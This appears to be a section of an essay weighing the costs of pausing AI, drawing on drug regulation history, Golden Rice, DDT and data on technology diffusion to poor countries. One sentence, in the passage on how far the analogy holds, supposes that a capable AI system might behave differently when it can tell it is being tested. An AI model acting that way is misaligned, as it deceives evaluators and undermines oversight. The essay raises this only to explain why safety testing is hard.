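Suppose a patient dies of cancer during a pause, and AI would otherwise have produced a cure in time. Everyone can agree to count her among the lives lost to the delay, but readers of Bostrom's paper argued online about whether the people who imposed the pause harmed her.

One participant, who favours acceleration, wrote that if someone stops a cure from being developed and he dies, it makes no difference to him whether they call it a "foregone benefit". His opponent replied that we sue a factory that gives people cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency that turns down her grant. The opponent also argued that the sick have no general right to the discoveries scientists might make, and that most people would say the disease killed the patient.

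The first participant answered that a pause is different because a government would impose it by force. If someone stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, he argued, the patient would certainly be harmed. His opponent agreed about the surgeon but didn't think the harm depended on force. He argued that a surgeon who freely walks away in the middle of an operation also harms the patient, while someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist and not her future beneficiaries. The first participant thought lawsuits were irrelevant because what matters is whether we should try to prevent the death.

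He is right that the label does not change the number of deaths, but it can change how much justification a policy needs. His opponent worried that people hold a policy that does harm to a higher standard than one that fails to prevent it, so the word "harm" puts an extra burden on supporters of regulation. He suggested saying instead that heavy regulation has a cost in lives, which counts the deaths without accusing anyone of causing them.

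Like Andreessen's talk of murder, the distinction between harming people and failing to save them applies to haste as well as delay. A developer whose system kills people has harmed them as plainly as the factory did, so anyone who accepts the distinction must give those deaths more weight than an equal number that faster progress would have prevented, which favours caution. Someone who rejects it can compare the two numbers directly, but then can't consistently treat a ban as worse than a release that leads to as many deaths.

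Different ways of slowing AI also resemble different surgeon cases. A company that decides not to train a larger model is like the scientist who retires. A government that forbids the training is closer to the disputed case of the person who forces her out. A government that bans a diagnostic app a clinic already relies on is like someone who stops an operation halfway through, and the resulting deaths would be hard to describe as merely a forgone benefit.

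## Past cases of costly caution: drug approval, genetically modified crops and DDT

For decades, drug regulators have risked approving drugs too early or too late, and economists have tried to measure the losses from each mistake. Their findings are the best historical evidence that caution can do harm. People who argue this often also claim that, in poor countries, activists held back a vitamin-enriched rice and environmentalists took away the insecticide DDT. The evidence is weaker for the rice and weakest for DDT.

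### The invisible graveyard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, can err by approving a harmful drug or by holding back a good one. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the agency has much more to fear from the first mistake. In a passage reprinted by AEI, a Washington think tank, he writes that newspapers tell the stories of people killed by a bad drug, while those who die because a good one was not available lie in an "invisible graveyard". In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, Kazman asks how many people died waiting for the FDA to approve a drug that will now start saving lives.

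The FDA can more easily notice that it has approved a harmful drug than that it has held back a good one. According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the first mistake corrects itself because doctors can trace injuries to the drug, but nobody can trace a death to a drug the patient never took.

There is some direct evidence of this incentive. Seidman's 1977 account in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* quotes an FDA commissioner who could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. The commissioner had a motive to blame Congress, and Seidman mentions one drug that the FDA probably approved partly because Congress took an interest in it. Still, few officials would fail to notice that approving a drug was more likely to draw criticism than not approving one. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted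 in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, thinks most of them do their best under a mandate that punishes only one kind of error.

The public sometimes notices the deaths caused by slow regulatory approval, known as the "invisible graveyard". During the Covid pandemic, many people blamed the FDA for holding up home tests. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) welcomed this wider support for a view that mostly libertarians had held.

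With AI, the victims are hard to see on both sides. A patient who died because of a pause could not point to the drug she was missing, since no one would have discovered it, and nobody has yet died in an AI catastrophe. Seidman notes that a preference for visible victims can also lead to too little protection, as when governments spend freely to rescue a trapped miner but neglect mine safety. So the invisible graveyard explains why a drug regulator might be too cautious, but it gives little reason to expect the same of governments deciding about frontier AI.

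### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

A German company introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. Thousands of their babies had severely deformed limbs. The William S. Merrell Company licensed the drug and applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because Merrell had supplied too little evidence. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* nevertheless counts 17 American cases. Merrell had already given the drug to nearly 20,000 patients through doctors who were supposedly testing it, and the law did not require the doctors to tell patients that it was experimental.

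The scandal helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to show through controlled trials that it worked. The FDA gained more control over trials, and researchers had to obtain patients' consent in most cases. The agency also had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas previously sales could begin automatically if the agency did not object in time.

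Hooper and Henderson, in an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the 1962 Kefauver-Harris drug law a worse disaster than thalidomide itself. They argue that it would have done little to prevent the harm from thalidomide, because the drug was unsafe and the law's main new demand was proof of effectiveness. They are right about that demand, but most of the Americans harmed got the drug in loosely supervised tests, which other parts of the law addressed.

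### What Peltzman found

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the standard estimate of the harm the law caused. Peltzman counted "new chemical entities", drugs based on a formula that no one had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law, from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed, so Peltzman needed to estimate what would have happened without it. Using data for 1948 to 1962, he modelled the number of new drugs based on how many prescriptions people bought, how much they spent on doctors, and how many drugs were already available. The model accounted for the early fall and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law. A comparison with Britain supports his conclusion,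 since the United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 and about half as many in 1966–71.

To judge whether the 25 drugs lost each year would have been useful, Peltzman looked at how well new drugs sold over time. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned the truth, but it held up over the four years after a drug's introduction. He concluded that little money had been wasted on ineffective drugs before the law, so the law could save little. According to Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $350 million to $450 million through fewer drugs, less information and weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

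### Can doctors tell which drugs work?

Peltzman's method assumes that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. But many patients get better without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. After outside experts reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, the FDA found about a third of them ineffective. If doctors went on prescribing those drugs, steady sales are weak evidence of how well they worked.

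Peltzman had checked his result against expert opinion. The American Medical Association's reviewers had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, either because the drug might not work or because a cheaper one would do as well. Those 16 lost market share at an average of 12.9 percent a year, so doctors were learning to avoid them, but at that rate a drug would still have about two-thirds of its original share after three years. The reviewers had doubts about only 9 of 94 drugs from 1964–70, which suggests that the law did some good, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

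Congress gave Peltzman's estimate a hostile reception. At hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told him that he had no case unless he could name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Both had a point, since no one can name an undiscovered drug, but an estimate of such losses depends heavily on the model behind it. An economist on a later government review panel thought the evidence could not support a firm judgement either way.

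Peltzman measured the loss from the law in dollars of consumer benefit, not in lives. In a longer study that considered safety, he cautiously concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He suspected, though, that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster progress. People who cite him as proof that the law killed large numbers of people claim more than he did.

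### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell listed the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that Americans had got many useful ones later or not at all. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff blamed a single reviewer who thought there were already enough drugs. The agency first denied that patients were missing anything. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau withdrew that claim and admitted that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the legal standards. By then Wardell thought the FDA had improved markedly.

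One of his examples shows how hard it is to weigh the gains and losses from caution. Practolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions, was sold in Britain but not in the United States, and it suited some asthma patients who could not take the American alternative. After several years of use, British doctors found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and the company withdrew it from general use. The drug's absence from the United States had deprived some patients of a useful treatment but had also protected patients from these side effects.

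Estimates of deaths from the drug lag need the same care. The Daily Signal says as many as 100,000 Americans died waiting for beta blockers. It bases this on the FDA's 1981 statement that the first one approved for heart attack survivors might save up to 17,000 lives a year, which implies a delay of about six years. But much of the evidence that the drug prevented these deaths came from a Norwegian trial published in 1981. The delay caused the earlier deaths only if doctors would have prescribed the drug widely to heart attack survivors without that evidence.

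### Faster approval and its failures

In the 1980s people with AIDS spoke out about the deaths caused by slow drug approval. In October 1988 the campaign group ACT UP protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency adopted accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a rise in immune cells or a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. In the same year Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews.

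Some of the activists later had second thoughts. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush approval of a new HIV drug, because patients needed a larger trial to learn whether it would help them.

Early signs that a drug works can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a large trial found that patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those taking a placebo. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a larger trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim examined 93 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2019 and found that later trials had shown longer survival for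 only 19. Some of the rest may still help patients in other ways, and some trials had not finished.

These failures complicate the claim that approvals of bad drugs correct themselves. Correction often depends on a good trial, and companies have less reason to finish one once they can sell the drug.

Mulligan finds in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time mainly by overlapping the stages and manufacturing doses before they knew the results.

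### How much error is right for each disease

Isakov and her co-authors treat the choice between the two mistakes as a calculation. A trial of a useless drug will sometimes succeed by luck, and regulators usually want the chance of that to be no more than 2.5 percent. Relaxing this threshold lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the threshold α that minimises the expected harm, which has roughly this form:

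(chance the drug is useless) × α × (harm of approving it) + (chance the drug works) × β(α) × (harm of rejecting it)

Here β(α) is the chance that the trial misses a drug that works, and it falls as α rises. The estimates of harm come from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States.

The working-paper version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* puts the best significance threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective therapy, at 27.9 percent, about eleven times the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it finds even the usual threshold too lax. The calculation therefore supports faster approval of drugs for dying patients, but more caution for patients with more to lose from a bad drug.

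Suppose companies test 100 drugs that work and 100 that don't, in trials that detect a working drug 80 percent of the time at the usual threshold. Regulators would approve 2 or 3 useless drugs and miss 20 good ones. At the looser threshold of 27.9 percent, they would approve about 28 useless drugs and miss about 1 good one. The looser threshold is better if missing a good drug is more than about 1.4 times as bad as approving a useless one.

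The answer depends on how likely a drug is thought to be to work before anyone tests it, and people can disagree about that. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods treats this starting estimate as information from before the study instead of personal belief. The post presents the open use of such information as the main advantage of Bayesian methods.

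### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is closer to the argument about the worst-off than drug approval in the United States, which mostly affects people in a rich country. Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists inserted two genes that restart beta-carotene production in the grain and turn it yellow. The rice is meant for children who eat little besides rice. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

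*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life, through blindness and illness as well as early death, because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. The estimate uses a pessimistic forecast in which the rice saves about 204,000 such years annually, roughly a tenth of what India loses to vitamin A deficiency. Over ten years that comes to 2.04 million, which is the T × B of the earlier calculation about delay. The paper gets 1.4 million by discounting later years at 3 percent a year.

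Wesseler and Zilberman also estimate that the Indian government must have seen a cost of at least $199 million a year in approving Golden Rice, if it was weighing costs and benefits and still chose to wait. This is not an estimate of the harm done by the delay. They infer the figure from the delay and take it as a measure of the opponents' power. If part of the delay had another cause, such as the lack of a finished product, the inference fails for that part.

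The calculation assumes that Indian farmers could have had the rice in 2002. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* goes further, claiming that only regulatory approval was missing. That is doubtful. The first version contained only about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice, and Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat three kilograms a day to get enough vitamin A. In 2005 scientists announced a version with up to about 35 micrograms per gram. If Greenpeace's figure was right for the first version, a child would need only about 140 grams a day of the richest rice, an ordinary helping. Breeders then had to cross the new genes into varieties that farmers already grew. In field trials the developers reported in 2014, their leading candidate yielded less than local rice, and they switched to a different version.

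Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders, and that regulation caused some of the technical delay. A genetic insertion lands in a different place each time, and regulators license each one separately. Because each licence is expensive, the developers concentrated on one insertion and bred it into local varieties instead of testing several in parallel. This is a good reason not to treat technical and regulatory delay as separate, but it does not show that the rice would have been ready in 2002. For each year the rice would have been late even without regulation, the undiscounted total falls by about 204,000 healthy life years. Neither of their papers estimates how much of the delay each cause accounts for.

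The Philippine case is clearer because the rice had already been developed. In July 2021, Philippine regulators became the first in the world to allow commercial planting. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 after Greenpeace, the farmers' network Masipag and others sued. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, the judges cited conflicting scientific views, although food safety regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had assessed the rice favourably. Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the judges based their order on the lack of "full scientific certainty", a standard that almost no new product could meet. The country's national science academy objected to the delay.

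PhilRice, the public institute that helped develop the rice, appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In June 2026, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* referred to Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the approval rules. By then, regulators had used those rules to approve another modified rice, enriched with iron and zinc.

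Opponents of these crops also make an economic argument. Masipag holds that malnutrition comes from poverty, high prices and low wages, and that company-owned seeds could push small farmers into debt. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that the world would not need Golden Rice if affordable alternatives reached everyone, and that vitamin A deficiency has fallen in the Philippines. But they say the deficiency persists in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa, even though supplements and better diets have been available there for years.

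### DDT

The US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of the insecticide DDT in 1972, mainly because it harmed wildlife. The ban applied to the United States, which had already eliminated malaria, and it allowed public health uses and exports. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricts DDT worldwide but allows countries to use it against disease-carrying insects. The popular story that environmentalists had DDT banned and millions of Africans then died of malaria leaves out these exceptions.

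Malaria was already returning before 1972. Sri Lanka had cut its cases to 17 in 1963, stopped routine spraying, and suffered an epidemic of about half a million cases by the end of the decade. India kept using DDT against malaria, yet its cases rose from about 100,000 in the mid-1960s to more than six million in 1976. Funding and attention had declined in both countries, and mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT. Scientists had found resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece by the early 1950s. Farmers sprayed far more DDT on crops than health workers sprayed in houses, which sped up resistance, so a ban on farm use may have kept DDT effective for longer. The global malaria eradication campaign of 1955 to 1969 had left out most of tropical Africa, where most of the deaths were.

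Caution about DDT did harm in some places. Some aid donors were reluctant for years to pay for it, and the World Health Organization did not strongly endorse indoor spraying with it again until 2006. South Africa switched to other insecticides in 1996. Mosquitoes resistant to the replacements spread, and reported malaria cases rose to more than 60,000 in 2000. Cases fell steeply after the government brought DDT back, though new malaria drugs arrived at about the same time. Some people probably died because governments and donors avoided DDT, but nobody has shown that a ban killed millions.

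### How far the analogy with AI holds

With most drugs, the person who takes the risk is also the person who hopes to benefit. A looser standard therefore makes sense for pancreatic cancer drugs, because the patients have little to lose and a bad drug harms nobody else. An AI tool that helps a nurse in Rwanda diagnose her patients is similar, and regulators could reasonably judge it as they would a medical device. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI would fall on everyone, including healthy people and people who never use it. A dying patient may be right to accept that risk for herself, but a developer who accepts it on her behalf also accepts it for her children. Of the three cases, DDT is the closest to frontier AI, because farm spraying spread both pollution and resistance to people who had gained nothing from it.

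Some errors are easier to reverse than others. The FDA withdrew Makena after twelve years, and it could approve late a drug it had wrongly held back, but neither step helps patients who have died in the meantime. For that reason, Wesseler and Zilberman class about three-quarters of Golden Rice's health benefits as irreversible. Delay is therefore less reversible than its advocates sometimes suggest. Still, a society that has been too cautious or has approved a bad drug can change its policy. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to change policy, or the survivors would have no way to recover. The claim that approving too much corrects itself fails completely for such a catastrophe, while governments can end a pause whenever they choose. The claim holds fairly well for a faulty diagnostic app, provided someone checks how patients fare.

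Trials reveal a drug's dangers because harm usually appears in individual patients, and a few thousand volunteers resemble the millions who will take it later. Even so, thalidomide injured babies whose mothers seemed well, and practolol's side effects emerged only after years of use. To deal with such cases, Wardell proposed releasing new drugs earlier to selected doctors who would monitor them closely. Developers can release AI tools in much the same way, and a clinic can run an ordinary trial of one. It is much harder to test whether a very capable system would behave well once it had real power, since a safe trial must withhold that power. A system might also behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. Amodei thinks researchers can learn how alignment fails by studying today's models, which gives some hope, but they would still have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger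 ones.

Drug researchers now ask trial volunteers for consent, which they failed to do with thalidomide. Golden Rice is yellow, so anyone who would rather not eat it can usually tell. Nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. But nobody has asked patients whether they consent to a pause in AI development either, and a subsistence farmer in Niger has little say over whether development pauses or speeds up. When AIDS activists asked for experimental drugs, the FDA could let them take the risk without exposing everyone else. It could not do that for a patient who wants faster frontier AI, because her neighbours would share the risk.

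## How long new technologies take to reach poor countries

Regulators have kept useful drugs from patients for several years at a time. New technologies have usually taken longer than that to spread from rich countries to poor ones, often decades. Premise 3, that the relief will reach the worst-off, depends on whether AI and the things it helps discover will spread faster.

### Arrival and use

Economists distinguish two ways a country can be behind in technology. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in the country. Intensity of use is how widely people use it after it arrives. A country's adoption lag for telephones ends when its capital gets an exchange, but a farmer 200 kilometres away may wait another fifty years for a line.

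*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) used 25 technologies and 139 countries. It put the average lag at 42 years and found that non-Western countries used the technologies about 47 percent as intensively as Western ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper for the UN's intellectual property agency, added solar power, electric cars and recent mobile networks, and put the lag at 41 years and the relative intensity of use at 53 percent.

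Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so these economists infer the date from how its use grew. They start from yearly counts of things like telephones, ships or units of electricity. With some details left out, the model is:

log of use = country and period effects + income + intensity + trend + b × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term makes use grow quickly at first and then more slowly, because it rises at a rate of b divided by the years since arrival, which is four times as fast after five years as after twenty. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently, and the amount of bending gives D. Once the curve has flattened, the steady gap between it and the curves of Western countries gives the intensity of use.

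Poor people buy fewer telephones because they have less money. The model accounts for this, so the 47 percent shortfall is in addition to the one that low income would predict.

Both measures depend on the model being roughly right. Comin and Mestieri cannot rule out that a subsidy for one technology in one country distorted its curve and produced a false arrival date, but they got similar lags when they let the shape of the curve differ between countries. Fink and colleagues kept only 57 percent of their estimates after discarding imprecise ones and those that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

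The table gives some of their average lags. The last column converts their estimates of intensity into percentages.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 76% |
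| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

Fink and colleagues' fitted trend lines imply that a technology from 1820 took about 94 years to reach a typical developing economy and 39 to reach an advanced one. For a technology from 1980, both figures are about 13 years. Comin (2016) writes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years.

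Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries, by contrast, is wider for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. For inventions made before 1990, Fink and colleagues find that relative use in developing economies falls by about 0.3 percent for each later year of invention, or about a quarter over a century. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model attributes about three-quarters of that widening to differences in how technology spread, largely in adoption lags in the nineteenth century and in intensity of use in the twentieth. But premise 3 only requires that poor people gain from a technology, which they can do even while falling further behind.

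Mobile networks look like an exception because Fink and colleagues count everyone who lives within range of a 2G, 3G or 4G signal as a user, including people who cannot afford a phone. On this measure, they report that developing economies use 4G more intensively than advanced ones, and they take this as evidence that poor countries can skip a stage of development. For mobile phones themselves, the figure is 43 percent.

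Africa, where most of the extremely poor live, has taken up most of these technologies between 10 and more than 50 years later than the world average. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries adopt different technologies in much the same order, so a country that got tractors late probably got computers late too. They also found that, within a typical technology, countries close the gap by about 4 percent a year, which would halve it in about 17 years.

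Finally, Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Their average leaves out inventions that never reached countries like Niger, so the true delay is probably longer than 41 years.

### HIV drugs

From 1996, combinations of three drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one for patients in rich countries. The treatment cost $10,000 or more a year. A few clinics in Uganda and Senegal offered the drugs by 1998, so the adoption lag was only about two years. But at the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in Sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were receiving them. In 2004 AIDS killed about two million people worldwide.

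The price fell because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Indian companies could copy the drugs. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, and competition later pushed the price below $100. Many patients and health ministries still could not afford it. The Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment, began work in 2002, and the United States launched its own programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. By 2010, 14 years after patients in rich countries began to recover, about half of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment, by the guidelines of the time, were getting it.

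### Vaccines

The United States began vaccinating infants against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, in 2000. Rwanda became the first low-income country to do so in 2009. The original vaccine left out two strains that were common in Africa, because the manufacturer had designed it for children in rich countries. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries at a low price, which sped up adoption. India started in a few states in 2017 and went nationwide in 2021. Worldwide, the share of infants getting the full course did not reach half until around 2020.

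Covid vaccines arrived much faster. Britain gave its first doses outside trials in December 2020, and Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, eleven weeks later. But rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, a major manufacturer, held back exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries. The epidemic moved so fast that most of the damage to poor countries happened in those months, before vaccines were widely used there.

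### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir is an injection that protects against HIV for six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught the virus. In October 2024, before any regulator had approved the drug for prevention, its manufacturer, Gilead, licensed six companies to make cheap copies for 120 poorer countries. The FDA approved that use in June 2025, and the first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Kenya and South Africa scheduled their launches for 2026.

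The adoption lag was about five months. How widely the drug will be used is less certain. Donors aim to reach two million people over three years, but about 1.3 million people caught HIV in 2024, so the programme would have to be much larger to stop most infections. Generic manufacturers have promised a price of about $40 a year from 2027, compared with a US list price of about $28,000. The licences exclude several middle-income countries, including Brazil, where Gilead had tested the drug.

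### Mobile phones and mobile money

Sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and more than 40 in 2010, although some people held several. Phones spread faster than HIV drugs largely because companies could make money from poor customers, who bought credit in small amounts and shared handsets. The companies had to build towers but did not have to run wires to each house.

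In March 2007 the Kenyan mobile operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets people send money by text message. Within a few years most households in the country used it. Economists who followed Kenyan households estimated that M-Pesa had lifted about 194,000 of them, 2 percent of the country's total, out of extreme poverty. But M-Pesa failed in South Africa, where more people already had bank accounts, and closed there in 2016.

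Amodei guessed that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. HIV treatment took about 14 years to reach half of the African patients who needed it, and the pneumococcal vaccine took about 20 years to reach half the world's infants. Mobile phones came close to the pace Amodei guessed, but only if counted from 2000, more than twenty years after the first commercial networks. The rollout of lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, is some evidence that medicines can now spread faster.

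### How fast AI is spreading

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within days people in much of the world could use it if they had an internet connection. The adoption lag for chatbots was close to zero in many poor countries, but people there use them much less. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), a World Bank publication, reports that in May 2025 ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries, 8 times as high as in lower-middle-income countries, and 3 times as high as in upper-middle-income countries. The gap per person is wider still, because these ratios exclude people without internet access. The figures are more than a year old, and they miss countries such as China where other chatbots dominate.

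Mahler and colleagues identify several obstacles to AI adoption that a better model would not remove. In low-income countries, a five-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget, about 60 percent of which goes on food. Fewer than 5 percent of people there used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023. Models also work less well in languages with little text online. Reluctance to use AI seems to matter less, since *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in 47 countries in which 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in richer ones.

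In poor countries, the people who use AI for work are mostly well paid. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) analysed five samples, each of about a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from January 2025 to February 2026. They matched conversations to occupations and valued the time saved at local wages. The savings were worth 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income ones. These totals depend on rough guesses about Claude's market share and on Claude's own estimates of how long each task takes.

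Fan and Nguyen also built an index of how concentrated the savings are in better-paid occupations. It is zero when each occupation's share of the savings matches its share of employment, and close to one when nearly all the savings go to the best-paid occupations. The index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5 percent of workers.

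The method probably exaggerates this concentration in countries with few users. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides any task with too few conversations in a given country, which removes rare uses first. In the latest sample, 29 percent of conversations had no usable task label at the country level, compared with under 3 percent worldwide. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen could follow throughout, every visible conversation fell into a single occupational group, so the index could not change there. The index has begun to fall in some countries, dropping in 32 of 108 between August and November 2025 and in 53 of 110 over the next three months.

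*The Delegation Divide*, an October 2026 preprint by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, suggests that much of the gap in AI use between countries reflects the work people do. The economists had two AI models rate nearly 19,000 work tasks by how far an AI agent could take them over, then estimated the share of work in each country that an agent could at least partly do. That share was 49 percent in high-income countries, 35 percent in upper-middle-income, 28 percent in lower-middle-income and 23 percent in low-income countries, where more people do physical work. Across 101 countries, it correlated strongly with use of Claude (r = 0.86). The economists had predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their jobs implied, but they found no evidence of that.

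This result is compatible with the World Bank's eightfold gap because Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compare each country's position relative to the others, after putting both measures on a common scale. A country can rank equally low on both even though its share of suitable work is a little over half that of rich countries and its use of AI is an eighth. So "in line with their jobs" does not mean that an office worker in Lagos uses AI as much as one in London. The ratings are also based on the assumption that a job involves the same tasks everywhere as in the United States. Anthropic's models produced the ratings and Anthropic supplied the data on use, which could inflate the correlation.

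If jobs explain most of the gap, cheaper internet would close only part of it, because AI agents can help little with manual jobs such as breaking stones. People in these jobs might still ask a chatbot about a child's fever, but the IMF paper estimates only the value of time saved on occupational tasks.

### Cheap and open-weight models

Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so that anyone can download, adapt and run them. Other companies can compete to offer these open-weight models, which pushes prices towards the cost of running them, much as competition from Indian manufacturers lowered the price of HIV drugs. A university in Nairobi can also adapt a model to Swahili without asking the developer, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is published.

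A free model still needs a computer to run on. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's data centre capacity in June 2025, according to Mahler and colleagues, though they can rent capacity abroad if their internet connections are good enough. Small models that run on a phone avoid this problem. A farmer with a smartphone can photograph a diseased leaf and get an answer using little or no mobile data. Open weights remove one cost, much as the 2001 offer of HIV drugs at $350 a year did, but the costs of the phone, the data and the training remain.

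### What the record implies for premise 3

AI could reach the worst-off as a tool they use or through discoveries others make with it. The tools will probably spread as mobile phones did, arriving quickly and then reaching poor people unevenly as prices fall. New medicines will spread like earlier ones, however fast the laboratory work becomes. Suppose a frontier model finds an important new drug that goes on sale in 2035. If it spreads as lenacapavir did, the first African patients will get it within months. If it spreads as HIV treatment did, it will not reach half of the African patients who need it until 2049, when a Zambian who is 30 today will be 53. Many people who are gravely ill now, in Zambia or Canada, will die before it goes on sale.

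Premise 3 is therefore plausible for many of today's young poor, but weak for those who are already dying. As the earlier calculation showed, delaying AI does harm even if new technologies take a long time to reach poor countries, but the harm is smaller if fewer people there ever use them. If only half of the patients in a country ever get a drug, a year's delay causes about half as many extra deaths there as it would if everyone got it.

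New technologies may reach poor countries faster than past ones did, because copying software costs almost nothing, most of the phones and networks already exist, and donors have had twenty years to learn from HIV. But the record may also understate the delays, since the studies leave out technologies that never spread. The fast start of lenacapavir relied on licences that Gilead chose to grant and on donors' money, neither of which is certain for the next drug. Weak health systems could also delay a treatment that needs more than an injection twice a year.

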